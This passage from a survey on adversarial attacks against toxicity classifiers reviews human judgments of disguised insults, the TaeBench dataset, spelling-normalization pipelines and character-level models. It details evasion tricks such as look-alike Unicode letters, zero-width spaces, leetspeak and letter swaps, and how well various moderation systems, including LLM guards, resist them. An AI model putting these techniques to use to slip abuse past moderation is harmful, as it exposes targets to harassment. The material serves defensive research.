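Platforms have the missing data but publish little of it. In a 2024 University of Illinois interview, *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun noted that there were no public statistics on TikTok's moderation practices. A platform could estimate how often disguised insults get past its classifier by asking moderators to identify them in a random sample of all submitted comments, including blocked ones, and counting how many got through.

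## Whether readers still find the altered text toxic

A disguised insult that gets past a classifier is a successful attack only if people still read it as an insult. If the edit has turned it into a compliment or an unreadable string, the classifier was right to let it through, and the attack success rate shouldn't count it. Researchers need human readers to judge this, but they have asked them several different questions.

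### Four different questions

Researchers can ask whether the edited text is readable to people, keeps the original meaning, is still toxic, and seems to have been written by a person. An edit can meet some of these criteria but not others. The table gives plausible answers for five invented edits of "You're an idiot".

| Edited text | Readable | Same meaning | Toxic | Looks human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
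| You're an idiiot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| You're an ĩďĩőť | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| You're a baboon | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| You're a genius | Yes | No | Only if ironic | Yes |
| You're an iqxvt | No | No | No | No |

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study of attacks that replace words, distinguishes validity from naturalness. An edited text is valid if it keeps the original's label. Naturalness covers whether readers suspect a computer of altering the text, whether they see grammar errors, whether the text is clear, and whether the meaning has survived. For an insult, validity determines whether the attack worked, because grammar errors don't stop a text from being insulting, and people make such errors too.

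### Reading the altered text

Eger and colleagues tested VIPER's look-alike letters on six university employees and students, who tried to write out the original sentences. With simple accented letters, the readers restored 75% of the sentences exactly. They copied only 72.5% exactly when nothing had been altered, because people make copying mistakes. With less obvious look-alikes and 80% of the characters affected, they got at least 93% of the characters right. But the sentences weren't abusive, and the readers knew they had to decipher them, while someone scrolling past a comment may not make the effort.

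The number of altered letters is a poor guide to whether people can read a word. In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) showed 150 crowd workers two disguised versions of the same word and asked which was easier to read, with "both equally" and "neither" as further options. Where three workers judged the same pair, all three agreed on 49% of the pairs and two agreed on another 44%. A statistical model given only the number of changed letters and the closeness of the look-alikes matched the researchers' own judgments 57% of the time. A rule that allows one or two altered letters therefore doesn't guarantee a readable word, and it excludes many heavier disguises that people can read. However, the workers saw each word alone, and context such as "You're an" before a disguised "idiot" would have helped them.

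Swapped letters slow readers down somewhat. *Reading without spaces* describes an eye-tracking experiment with sentences such as "The boy cuold not slove the probelm". People read them fairly fluently but looked at words for longer and went back more often. According to *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading*, swaps at the start of a word, as in "rpoblem", disrupt reading most, while swaps inside a word disrupt it less. This supports Gröndahl and colleagues' decision to leave the first and last letters in place.

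Swapping letters also leaves a word easier to recognize than replacing them does. In *Single Word Reading in the Real World*, Mirault and Grainger (2021) put made-up words on road signs in a driving simulation and asked people whether each was a real word. "Hihgway" was harder to reject than "Hifpway", evidently because it still resembled "highway". By the same reasoning, "idoit" should be easier to recognize than "ixeot". *Flexible letter-position coding in Chinese-English L2 bilinguals* notes that people identify words with swapped letters more easily in a meaningful sentence than alone.

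People can often understand text even when words are written from top to bottom. In *VertAttack* (2024), three crowd workers read each of 100 film reviews altered in this way, and their majority vote identified the reviewer's opinion correctly 77% of the time, compared with 7% to 26% for automated classifiers. The workers scored only 81% on the original reviews, so most of their errors probably came from the reviews themselves. Without the original reviews for comparison, all of these errors would have been attributed to the attack.

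### Meaning and apparent authorship

Rusert and colleagues had crowd workers rate 50 tweets in which their attack had replaced words. Three workers judged how easy each altered tweet was to read, other workers did the same for the originals, and three more compared the meaning of the two versions. The table gives the majority verdicts.

| | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original is easy to read | 74% | 26% | 0% |
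| Edited tweet is easy to read | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| Edited tweet means the same | 62% | 34% | 4% |

The difference in readability is two tweets. The loss of meaning is larger, but the 62% is based on only 50 tweets, so its margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

The workers judged whether the edited tweets kept their original meaning, which doesn't establish whether they were still toxic. One tweet called someone "a shameless pig", and the edited version said "a self-promotion baboon". The workers decided that it kept only part of the meaning, but it is still an insult. In another tweet, "awful" replaced a swear word. The workers thought the meaning had survived, although the new wording is milder. The share of edited tweets that were still toxic could therefore be higher or lower than 62%.

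Le and colleagues compared ANTHRO, which uses spellings collected from real posts, with TextBugger on toxic comments for which both attacks had fooled BERT. Readers saw the original with both edited versions and chose the edit that better preserved the meaning. In a separate task, they chose the edit that a person was more likely to have written. They could also answer that they couldn't decide. In the table, 1 would mean that readers always preferred ANTHRO and 0.5 that they had no preference.

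| Readers | Better meaning | More likely human |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Professional annotators | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 50% and 40% for ANTHRO, but these percentages measure how far the scores exceed 0.5, not how many more comments kept their meaning. Comparing two altered versions of a comment also can't show how many comments kept their meaning, because the better version may still preserve it poorly.

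Readers said they preferred ANTHRO's "stuupid" to "sutpid" and its "dummb" to "dub" because the ANTHRO spellings looked like real typos and kept the sound of the word. Some relied on what they had seen on Reddit and YouTube, and others searched Reddit for the spelling. Familiarity with online slang may therefore affect readers' judgments as much as the text does.

For NoisyHate, Ye and colleagues showed each altered sentence beside its clean version to five crowd workers. The workers had to click on the altered word, and the team dropped sentences where they failed to find it, which left 1,707 of 2,120. The workers accepted 1,339 of these (78%). They accepted 89% of the sentences in which capitals brought out a second word, as in "repubLIEcans", but rejected more than 30% of those with missing letters or special characters.

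This 78% is hard to interpret because one question covered several things. NoisyHate asked crowd workers how well the altered word could replace the clean one, and explained this as evading detection while keeping a similar meaning or sound. Workers can't know what evades a classifier. They also didn't label the altered sentences for toxicity, so NoisyHate's toxicity labels all come from the original comments.

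### Asking directly about toxicity

*White-to-Black* reports that annotators judged 90% of the unaltered toxic sentences and 88% of the attacked ones toxic. The 150 sentences also included harmless ones, and annotators never saw both versions of the same sentence, so they couldn't use the original to work out what the edited one meant.

These annotators found about 90% of the sentences labeled toxic to be toxic before the attack and 88% after it, so the edits can account for only about 2 percentage points. However, these edits changed only a few letters, and replacing whole words is more likely to change whether readers find a sentence toxic.

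### TaeBench

*TaeBench* (Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest check of this kind. The Amazon team, which includes two of ToxicTrap's developers, ran 25 search attacks on three classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT. Twenty of the attacks were variants of ToxicTrap, and the others included TextBugger and DeepWordBug. The attacks produced 936,742 texts that fooled a classifier.

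Some altered comments were no longer toxic, so the classifier was right to stop flagging them. For example, "We have incompetent idiots running Seattle and this state!" became a sentence about "capable geeks". But "Because Sword is an imbecile!" became "Because Sword is an knucklehead!", which is still an insult.

Zhu and colleagues filtered the texts in four steps:

1. They removed exact duplicates, which different attacks had often produced from the same comment.
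2. They removed texts with poor grammar, using an automatic checker.
3. They removed texts that a BERT model, trained on human ratings, classified as unnatural.
4. They kept only texts that two further models both judged toxic. One was a RoBERTa classifier trained on human ratings of attacked texts, and the other was Mistral-7B, a small language model, with five examples in its prompt.

People then rated a random sample of 200 texts from each stage. Three judged toxicity and three judged naturalness, and a fourth person settled any disagreement.

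| Stage | Texts left | Toxic | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural texts removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

The filters removed 72% of the texts. More than two thirds of the removed texts were duplicates, so 72% is not the share of attacks that failed. Human raters judged 11.5% of the raw texts to be non-toxic.

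The last filter also removed many texts that were still toxic. By the raters' estimate, there were about 353,000 toxic texts before it and about 249,000 after it, so roughly 104,000 of the 137,000 texts it removed, or three in four, were probably toxic. This figure is rough because it relies on samples of 200, but most of the removed texts must have been toxic even if the samples were somewhat unrepresentative. The filter kept a text only if both models classified it as toxic, and Mistral's accuracy was only 76%. TaeBench may therefore lack the altered texts whose toxicity is hardest for a model to recognize.

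The instructions to raters also affect the results. They defined toxicity broadly enough to include a polite request for sexual advice, which few people would call an insult. When judging naturalness, raters were told to consider whether the writer seemed to have replaced characters on purpose to hide the meaning. People who disguise insults do this, so a text can be rated unnatural and still be typical of real abuse.

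### Correcting the success rate

Multiplying an attack's success rate by the share of successful texts that people still find toxic gives its valid success rate. Suppose a classifier catches 100 toxic comments, and an attack changes its label on 80 of them. If readers find 60% of those 80 altered texts toxic, the attack has succeeded 48 times, and its valid success rate is 0.80 × 0.60, or 48%. In the other 32 cases, the label changed because the text was no longer toxic.

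TaeBench's figures imply a smaller correction. ToxicTrap's basic loop fooled the DistilBERT models 99% of the time. If 88.5% of those texts were still toxic, the success rate counting only toxic texts would be about 88%. This is an approximation because the 88.5% covers texts from all 25 attacks, and ToxicTrap's variants produced two thirds of those texts.

The rate falls further if a text must be both toxic and natural. Between 68% and 80% of the raw texts meet this stricter standard, depending on how many fail both requirements, so the 99% would fall to between 67% and 79%. That standard suits an attacker who must also fool a suspicious moderator, but the first correction is enough for one who only wants to insult someone.

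Readers need to rate texts that fooled the classifier, because edits that remove an insult are especially likely to fool it. Rusert and colleagues describe their 50 tweets only as modified, without saying whether they fooled the classifier. Multiplying their attack success rates by 62% could therefore misestimate how often an attack fools the classifier with a tweet that is still toxic, even if every tweet that kept its meaning also stayed toxic.

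A corrected rate can also make a classifier look safer than it is, because search attacks stop at the first edit that flips the label. In the example above, the 48% is what the program achieved unaided. If a person rejected the 32 failed edits and let the program continue, it might find other edits to some of those texts that flip the label and still read as toxic.

Zhu and colleagues used TaeBench to test four moderation systems that had not been used to create the texts. The table gives the percentage of toxic texts each system missed. All four systems date from 2024 or earlier.

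| System | Clean comments | Edited comments | Clean tweets | Edited tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9 | 36 | 18 | 36 |
| OpenAI moderation | 24 | 22 | 25 | 36 |
| Llama Guard | 44 | 77 | 27 | 67 |
| NeMo Guardrails with GPT-3.5 | – | 9 | – | 7 |

The paper's attack success rates for edited texts include abuse that a system would have missed without the edits. OpenAI's service missed 22% of the edited comments but slightly more of the clean ones, so its rate is no evidence that the edits worked. Llama Guard missed 77% of the edited comments, compared with 44% of the clean ones. This comparison is rough, because TaeBench can contain many versions of one comment and leave out other comments entirely.

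NeMo Guardrails may have done even better on TaeBench than its figures show. Raters considered about 6% of the texts harmless, and a perfect classifier would be marked as missing those. But NeMo Guardrails also flagged 60% of a small set of harmless comments that had been edited to look toxic to a classifier. The 2026 tests of newer models in *Harder to Defend* partly avoided the problem of harmless texts in the test set, because a separate judge had confirmed that each text was toxic.

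### Whether a disguised insult hurts less

Readers may agree that "1d10t" is an insult and still find it less hurtful than "idiot". Research on swearing gives some reason to expect this.

Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, asked 24 people to read aloud two strong swear words, euphemisms such as "F-word", and neutral words such as "drum" and "D-word". Electrodes on their fingers measured changes in the skin's electrical resistance, a sign of emotional arousal. Participants responded more strongly to the swear words than to the euphemisms, although they knew which words the euphemisms stood for. "Drum" and "D-word" produced no such difference.

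Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce suggest that people learn to associate the sound of a swear word directly with an unpleasant feeling, and that the same could happen with its spelling. They remark that people react much less to a clothing company's brand name that is a swear word with two letters swapped, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge another possible explanation, that a euphemism signals a wish not to offend.

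Neither explanation applies easily to disguised insults. Euphemisms change the sound of a word, but "stuupid" sounds almost the same as "stupid". *The sound of swearing* found that altered swear words such as "frigging" contain more soft sounds than the originals, 29 compared with 12 across the words studied. Someone who writes "1d10t" to get past a filter also usually wants to offend. Finally, the participants were saying the words themselves, not being insulted with them.

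Lafreniere, Moore and Fisher (2022), in *The Power of Profanity*, tested something closer to a perturbation. They showed 435 people a review of a portable battery that charged a phone "damn fast", "d@mn fast" or "darn fast". Readers thought the reviewer felt about equally strongly in all three cases (average ratings of 5.15, 5.10 and 4.91), but they thought the battery charged faster when the word was "damn". Disguising the word therefore weakened its effect on how readers judged the battery, but had no detectable effect on how strongly they thought the reviewer felt. An insult largely expresses the writer's feelings, so this result suggests that "1d10t" would keep much of its force. But "damn fast" is praise, and Lafreniere and colleagues warn that swearing at a person may work differently.

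None of these experiments measured how people react to a disguised insult aimed at them, such as "1d10t". Researchers could test this by showing one group an insult addressed to the reader in normal spelling and another group the same insult in disguised spelling, then asking both how hurtful it is and whether they would leave the discussion. The second question would match Perspective's definition of toxicity.

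### Which label the altered text should have

Researchers usually give a perturbed text the same label as the original. This is reasonable for doubled letters, inserted dots and swaps inside a word, as long as readers can still recognize the insult. The *White-to-Black* results support this practice for small letter changes. It is also reasonable for random words added to the end of a comment, but not for an added apology or a note that the writer is quoting someone else.

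When an attack replaces a word, someone needs to judge again whether the text is toxic. Replacing "imbecile" with "knucklehead" leaves the text toxic, but replacing "incompetent idiots" with "capable geeks" turns an insult into a compliment, and a classifier trained on the new text with the old label would learn to flag that compliment. The same check is needed when a misspelling produces another real word, as when TextBugger turns "garbage" into "garage". Readers would probably still understand "You're garage" as an insult, but they might miss the insult in a comment about somebody's house.

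Edits can also make harmless text toxic. Changing only the capitalization turns the neutral word "Democrats" into the insult "democRATs". When Zhu and colleagues reversed their attacks to get harmless comments flagged, the last filter kept only 4,193 of the 40,386 texts that reached it. Either the edits had often made harmless comments toxic, or the filter had made the same mistakes as the classifiers under attack.

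New labels should come from raters who see only the edited text, as its target would. Raters need the original to judge whether the meaning has changed, but seeing it also reveals what a garbled word is supposed to say. Labels can also record disagreement. If nine out of ten raters call the original toxic and six out of ten call the edited text toxic, labels of 0.9 and 0.6 preserve a difference that would be lost if both were simply labeled "toxic". If only two of the ten can read the edited text, it should no longer be labeled toxic, even though its writer intended the toxic meaning.

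## Restoring the original spelling before classification

Readers can usually work out which word a disguised spelling stands for. A program can try to do the same and pass the restored text to the classifier, a step researchers call normalization. Normalization does not require changing the classifier, so a site can also use it with an outside service such as Perspective.

### The steps of a pipeline

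Most pipelines chain several simple repairs. One workable order is:

1. Replace unusual forms and accents. Unicode, the standard that gives every character its code, lists plain equivalents for many decorative characters, such as full-width or bold letters. The program substitutes those, splits each accented letter into a letter and a separate accent mark, and deletes the mark.
2. Replace look-alikes. Unicode treats the Cyrillic "a" as a letter in its own right, so step 1 leaves it alone, and the program needs a table that pairs look-alikes with Latin letters.
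3. Delete zero-width spaces and other invisible characters.
4. Shorten repeated letters, as in "stuuupid".
5. Turn leetspeak digits and symbols back into letters.
6. Join letters that stand alone, as in "i d i o t", and split runs such as "youareanidiot".
7. Correct the spelling of any word that still isn't in the dictionary.

Someone might post "Scott is a stúpid idi_iot, a mor0n and a l o s e r", where the underscore stands for a zero-width space and the "o" in "mor0n" is Cyrillic.

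| Step | Change |
|---|---|
| 1. Forms and accents | stúpid → stupid |
| 2. Look-alikes | Cyrillic "o" → Latin "o" |
| 3. Invisible characters | idi_iot → idiiot |
| 4. Repeated letters | idiiot → idiot, Scott → Scot |
| 5. Leetspeak | mor0n → moron |
| 6. Word boundaries | a l o s e r → aloser |
| 7. Spelling | aloser → closer |

The result is "Scot is a stupid idiot, a moron and closer". The order of the steps matters because the two i's in "idi_iot" are adjacent only after step 3 removes the character between them. Step 4 repairs "idiot" but also changes "Scott" to "Scot", turning an insult to a man into one about a nationality. No later step can undo this, since "Scot" is a correct word. A rule that shortened only runs of three or more identical letters would leave "Scott" unchanged, but it would also fail to correct "idiiot".

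Step 6 goes wrong because the article "a" is also a letter standing alone. Step 7 then makes the error worse. A common kind of spelling corrector picks the dictionary word c, within a few edits of the typed word w, that has the highest P(c) × P(w | c), which is the frequency of c multiplied by the probability that someone who meant c would type w. "Aloser" is one edit from both "loser" and "closer", so the corrector may pick "closer" because it is the more common word.

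Leetspeak is ambiguous too. *thaulab@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a toxicity detector for gaming chat that replaces every 1 with an "i". This restores "1d10t" but turns "1053r", the 2018 experiment's spelling of "loser", into "ioser".

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Repairs work best when the attack picks its replacement characters from a fixed list. VIPER, which replaces random letters with look-alikes, lowered the accuracy of the five systems Rusert and colleagues tested by an average of 37 percentage points. When they replaced each nonstandard character with the letter in its official Unicode name, such as the "a" in "Latin small letter a with inverted breve", the average drop shrank to 7 points. One version of VIPER chooses its replacements by these same names, so the repair nearly reverses the attack. It would work less well against some Cyrillic letters, whose names give their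 sound rather than their shape, such as the letter that looks like "p" but is called "er".

Part of the remaining drop may come from the repair itself. Against VIPER's simpler version, each system's result after repair was the same whether the attack had altered 10% or 40% of the characters, which suggests that the repair had undone the attack's changes. MIDAS, the system without BERT, still lost 18 points. Perhaps the repair also changed emoji or other symbols that MIDAS relied on.

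Word segmentation was a less complete remedy. It reduced MIDAS's loss from 64 points to 33 when the attacker removed all spaces and added "love". Segmentation leaves "love" in place, but adding that word with the spaces intact caused a loss of only 8 points, so most of the remaining loss probably came from words that the segmenter split wrongly.

A longer table of look-alike characters isn't always better. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) compared its own table of 47 pairs with Unicode's full list of 1,861 on detectors of machine-written text.

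| | 47 pairs | Full list |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters removed | 62% | 98% |
| Clean documents altered | 3% | 15% |
| Detectors that flagged more clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

The full list maps many characters to the same letter. It turns a look-alike of capital "I" into a small "l", for instance, so a disguised "IDIOT" would become "lDlOT". Invisible characters are much easier to handle, because ordinary English text rarely needs them. Cleaning exactly restored 97% of the documents that contained zero-width spaces.

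*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), on the same detection task, found that normalizing the training data removed the disguised examples the classifier could learn from. Its final system trains on raw text and normalizes only the text it has to classify.

### Searching for known insults

A filter that only looks for insults doesn't need to correct every word. In 2017, Sergio Rojas-Galeano published a method that starts from a list of offensive words and searches a text for anything that could be a disguised version of one. Plain edit distance would work poorly here because "I;;d-I0t_5" is six edits from "idiots", even ignoring capitals, and "idiots" has only six letters. Rojas-Galeano's matching allows for look-alike symbols, inserted separators and repeated letters, which together account for all six edits.

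Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano tested this filter as a preprocessing step for Perspective. They took 24 toxic comments from Perspective's website, including all nine that Hosseini and colleagues had edited, and generated 1,000 disguised versions of each at a moderate and a heavy setting. Without the filter, the average score fell below about 0.5 for 18 of the comments at the moderate setting and 22 at the heavy one. With the filter, the average stayed within 0.03 of the clean score for 21 comments at the moderate setting and 20 at the heavy one, and no comment's average fell below 0.7. The filter about doubled the processing time.

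This is close to a best case, because the filter's list contained the toxic words from those same 24 comments and the disguises were kinds that the filter reverses. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano name two kinds that would be harder to reverse, swapped letters and groups of symbols that together look like one letter, such as "|-|" for "H". They also tested the disguises only on toxic comments, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the filter finds an insult that isn't there.

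They handled negation similarly, by deleting any negated insult. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 0.86 before the deletion and 0.25 after it. The rule helps with harmless sentences like this one, but it would also help someone who wrote "You're not an idiot, you're something worse".

### Recognizing words from their context

The surrounding words often show which correction is right. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton trained a recurrent network to restore the original spelling of each word in a sentence. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not their order. The input is therefore the same for "stupid" and "stpuid".

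They tested it on film reviews. BERT's accuracy at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones fell from 90% to 46% when an attacker tried every one-letter edit inside the longer words. The team then put the network in front of BERT and compared three ways of handling words the network couldn't identify.

| Treatment of unidentified words | Words wrong after repair | BERT's accuracy under attack | Sensitivity |
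|---|---|---|---|
| Leave as typed | 10.2% | 68% | 30% |
| Ask a second network, trained on more reviews | 6.9% | 73% | 15% |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6% | 75% | 11% |

An ordinary spell checker left 11.2% of the words wrong and raised BERT's accuracy to 67%. The most accurate repair method wasn't the most robust, and Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity. Sensitivity is the number of different inputs the classifier can receive after repair, divided by the number of misspellings the attacker tries, averaged over many sentences.

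Suppose an attacker tries 20 misspellings of "stupid", and the network restores 12 of them. If it leaves the other eight as typed, BERT can receive nine different versions, and the attacker has nine chances to find one that BERT misclassifies. The sensitivity is 9/20, or 45%. If the network replaces all eight with "a", BERT can receive only two versions, and the sensitivity is 10%.

Replacing unknown words with "a" would be riskier in a toxicity classifier than in a film review classifier, where a lost word is about as likely to be praise as criticism. In an abusive comment, the lost word may be the insult, and replacing it hides the insult from the classifier, as the attacker intended. In a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, the replacement also lowered accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84%, because the network changed correctly spelled names.

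Misspellings made by a program are easier to correct than those people write. Gröndahl and colleagues' spell checker repaired much of the damage from random letter swaps. Ye and colleagues ran four spelling correctors on NoisyHate, a dataset whose altered words come from social media, and counted how often each restored the clean spelling.

| Corrector | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Special characters | Mixed capitals | Capitals that form a second word | All |
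|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google search suggestions | 70% | 75% | 32% | 93% | 95% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 95% | 95% | 73% |
| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 94% | 96% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 87% | 93% | 58% |

The overall figures overstate the correctors' ability because Ye and colleagues converted the output to lower case before checking it, which by itself fixes nearly all the words with odd capitals. No corrector did well on all three of the other kinds of misspelling. Google did best on repeated and missing letters but restored only a third of the words with special characters, such as "5tupid". Pyspellchecker, a simple program that checks one word at a time, restored 81% of those. Ye and colleagues suggest that it does well because it always returns a guess, while the others tend to leave a word unchanged when their confidence is low. These gaps are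 consistent with ANTHRO's results, in which normalization barely reduced the success of human-written spellings against RoBERTa.

### Vectors for similar spellings

Any corrector that commits to a single word can pick the wrong one. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) found 26 English dictionary words that are one edit away from "like". They also examined ignoring the order of letters, which would match "stpuid" to "stupid". Of 466,551 dictionary words, 312,790 (67%) then had the same letters as at least one other word, and one collection of letters matched 116 words. They seem to have also ignored how often each letter occurs. Pruthi and colleagues' network avoids many of these collisions because it keeps the first and last letters and uses the rest of the sentence.

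Bhalerao and colleagues avoid the choice by giving similar spellings similar embeddings. Their method, Continuous Word2Vec, compares each word with a few hundred reference words picked to cover a wide range of spellings. The similarity of two words is the length of the shorter one divided by the edit distance between them, or twice the length if they are identical. "Idiot" has a similarity of 10 to itself, 5 to "idiiot" and 2 to "riot". A small network learns from these similarities to predict the words that occur nearby, so the final embedding reflects both spelling and use. The drawback is that the classifier can confuse unrelated words with similar spellings. Bhalerao and colleagues expect "probable" and "provable", for example, to end up with the same similarities to the reference words.

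The team, most of whom worked at Facebook, tested the embeddings on posts that beg for likes and comments, not on abuse. They perturbed every word of three letters or more. They also tried two rules, one that removes a separator repeated between letters, as in "t-e-x-t", and one that replaces look-alike characters. The table gives AUC-ROC.

| System | Clean | Perturbed | Perturbed, then repaired with the rules |
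|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| FastText | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Continuous Word2Vec (always with the rules) | 0.70 | – | 0.67 |

Continuous Word2Vec lost the least under attack, but FastText, an older method that builds embeddings from character n-grams, scored higher on repaired text than Continuous Word2Vec did on clean text. The two simple repair rules restored most of the score FastText had lost, so in this test they helped more than the new embeddings did.

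### Testing whole pipelines

In *Adversarial Text Normalization* (2022), Meta researchers Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov tested a set of rules for restoring spelling on hate speech. They used five RoBERTa models that other researchers had trained on successive rounds of deliberately difficult examples. The table shows the score, out of 100, of the model trained on all the rounds.

| Edit | Without repair | With repair |
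|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 |
| Zero-width characters | 47 | 80 |
| Decorative fonts | 50 | 79 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 59 | 79 |
| Inserted punctuation | 51 | 56 |
| Inserted spaces | 46 | 52 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as @ for "a" | 56 | 56 |
| Typos | 62 | 62 |

Restoring the original spelling undid nearly all the damage from unusual Unicode characters and didn't harm clean text. It did little to counter inserted punctuation and spaces, and its rules didn't cover typos or most look-alike keyboard characters.

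Bitton and colleagues then asked security specialists to disguise hateful text by hand. The specialists first used tricks they had seen online, then tried to get past the normalizer after receiving its code. On the resulting 98 texts, normalization raised the five models' average score only from 39.5 to 41.3. Many of the texts used typos and keyboard look-alikes. The score combines texts from both stages, so it doesn't show how much the code helped the specialists.

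The repair step that Górski and colleagues added to Baszta, their Polish safety classifier, replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, joins spaced-out letters, and also shortens repeated letters and reverses leetspeak. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They tested it on the requests in *Gadzi Język*. Baszta's average F1 on the unedited requests was 0.496.

| Edit | F1, no repair | F1, repaired | Decisions still changed after repair |
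|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 | 0.496 | 0% |
| Leetspeak | 0.415 | 0.471 | 2.4% |
| Added spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% |
| Several edits combined | 0.343 | 0.426 | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 3.0% |

The edits had lowered F1 by an average of 9 points. The repair recovered 6.9 of those points and reduced the share of changed decisions from 8.7% to 3.0%. It worked least well on combined edits, which are what a determined person would try. Górski and colleagues call the test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the attacks and the rules that reverse them. Every request in the set is harmful, so the figures don't measure mistakes on ordinary messages.

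### What repairs break

Rules that find hidden insults also find insults that nobody wrote. Coding Horror's *Obscenity Filters* describes a program that replaced "ass" with "butt" wherever the letters occurred, which turned "classic" into "clbuttic". A search that ignores spaces would find "ass" in "as slow". A spelling corrector that doesn't know the surname "Moran" might change it to "moron", which is one edit away. Repairs can also remove insults, as when shortening every double letter turns "ass" into "as".

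Removing accents does more harm in languages where they often distinguish words. Without its accent, the Polish word *sąd* ("court") becomes *sad* ("orchard"). Górski and colleagues chose not to restore missing accents because Baszta already performed well without them. Reversing leetspeak corrupts Arabic written in Latin letters, such as "3arabi", which may need back-transliteration instead.

Restoring the original spelling can remove an insult that the altered spelling carries. Ye and colleagues' test gives a corrector full credit for changing "democRATs" to "democrats", but they note that the change may make the word less toxic. Bhalerao and colleagues also warn that some groups alter spellings to avoid surveillance under repressive governments, and a tool that restores the original words works equally well for those governments.

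Attackers can also learn the restoration rules and work around them. Bhalerao and colleagues' separator rule acts only when the inserted character appears at least twice in a word, so "st.upid", one of the edits from 2017, passes through unchanged. They leave such cases to the embeddings. An attacker who finds that a site removes zero-width spaces can switch to typos, and then to slang if the typos fail. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of abuse among fans of romance games, found that nearly 40% of the toxic passages on the Chinese platform Weibo used some disguise. Slang and memes accounted for 26% of all toxic passages, and homophones and look-alikes for only 5%. The study proposes adding a list of community slang to the pipeline, but someone would have to keep the list up to date.

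Normalization is attractive because each rule takes little computation or programming effort and removes one of the attacker's options. Bitton and colleagues' program handled about 77 texts per second on an ordinary server processor, and developers can cover a new way of disguising words by writing one more function instead of collecting data and retraining a model. Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano add that attackers who respond by disguising words more heavily soon produce text that people can't read either.

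That argument is strongest for invisible characters and close look-alikes, the only character edits that don't make the text harder to read. Once a site removes them, the attacker has to make visible changes. The argument fails when the attacker changes the wording, because "knucklehead" is as easy to read as "imbecile" and no spelling rule will change it back. Shill and Nandi's cleaning restored none of the documents in which the attack had replaced words with synonyms.

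A site could avoid some of the damage by scoring each comment both as posted and as restored, and acting on the higher score. Restoration could then no longer lower a comment's score by changing the capitals in "DemocRATs" or deleting an insult. The classifier would have to run twice on every comment that the pipeline changed. Mr Moran's name would still count as an insult, so a moderator should look at comments that exceed the threshold only after restoration.

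## Classifiers that read characters or bytes

Restoring the original spelling requires guessing which word the writer meant. A classifier can avoid this step by processing the altered word directly as characters or bytes, which are small enough units that an edit damages only some of them.

### How much of a word survives

"Idiiot" keeps two of the three trigrams in "idiot", while a word-level model loses the whole word.

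To see the effect on the toxicity score, suppose a trigram model is based on the invented logistic regression from earlier sections, which has a constant of −3 and a weight of 5 for "idiot". The trigram model keeps the constant, divides the 5 equally among the three trigrams in "idiot", and gives every other trigram a weight of 0.

| Spelling | Original trigrams left | Score, trigram model | Score, word-level model |
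|---|---|---|---|
| idiot | 3 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| idiiot | 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| i.diot | 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| id iot | 1 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| idoit | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1d10t | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The trigram model still flags "idiiot" at a threshold of 0.5. It misses "idoit" because every trigram in a five-letter word contains the middle letter, so moving or replacing that letter destroys all three. Longer insults are harder to disguise this way. For example, replacing one letter in "ignorant" damages at most three of its six trigrams.

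Shorter runs of characters survive more edits but are weaker evidence. The "id" in "idiot" is still there in "idoit", but it also occurs in "hidden" and "video". The 2018 character models combined runs of one to five characters and withstood most of the six simple edits better than the word-level models did.

A neural network that reads single characters or bytes can also learn that people use "idoit" and "1d10t" the way they use "idiot". But its input doesn't show that some characters look alike. The letter "o" is byte 111, a zero is byte 48, and the Cyrillic "o" is the pair 208 and 190, so the model has to learn from examples that all three can stand for the same letter.

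### The cost of small units

*ByT5* estimates that text is about four times as long in bytes as in subword tokens. A transformer compares every unit with every other, so a comment of 50 subword tokens needs 2,500 comparisons in each layer, while the same comment in 200 bytes needs 40,000, or 16 times as many. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length, so the whole model slows down by a factor of less than 16.

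In UTF-8, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two and a Devanagari letter three, so a model that accepts 512 bytes has room for about 500 English letters but only about 170 Hindi ones.

Researchers working on toxicity classifiers have shortened the sequence by combining the letters of each word into a single embedding before the transformer processes them, or by merging neighboring bytes into blocks.

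### Rebuilding words from letters and context

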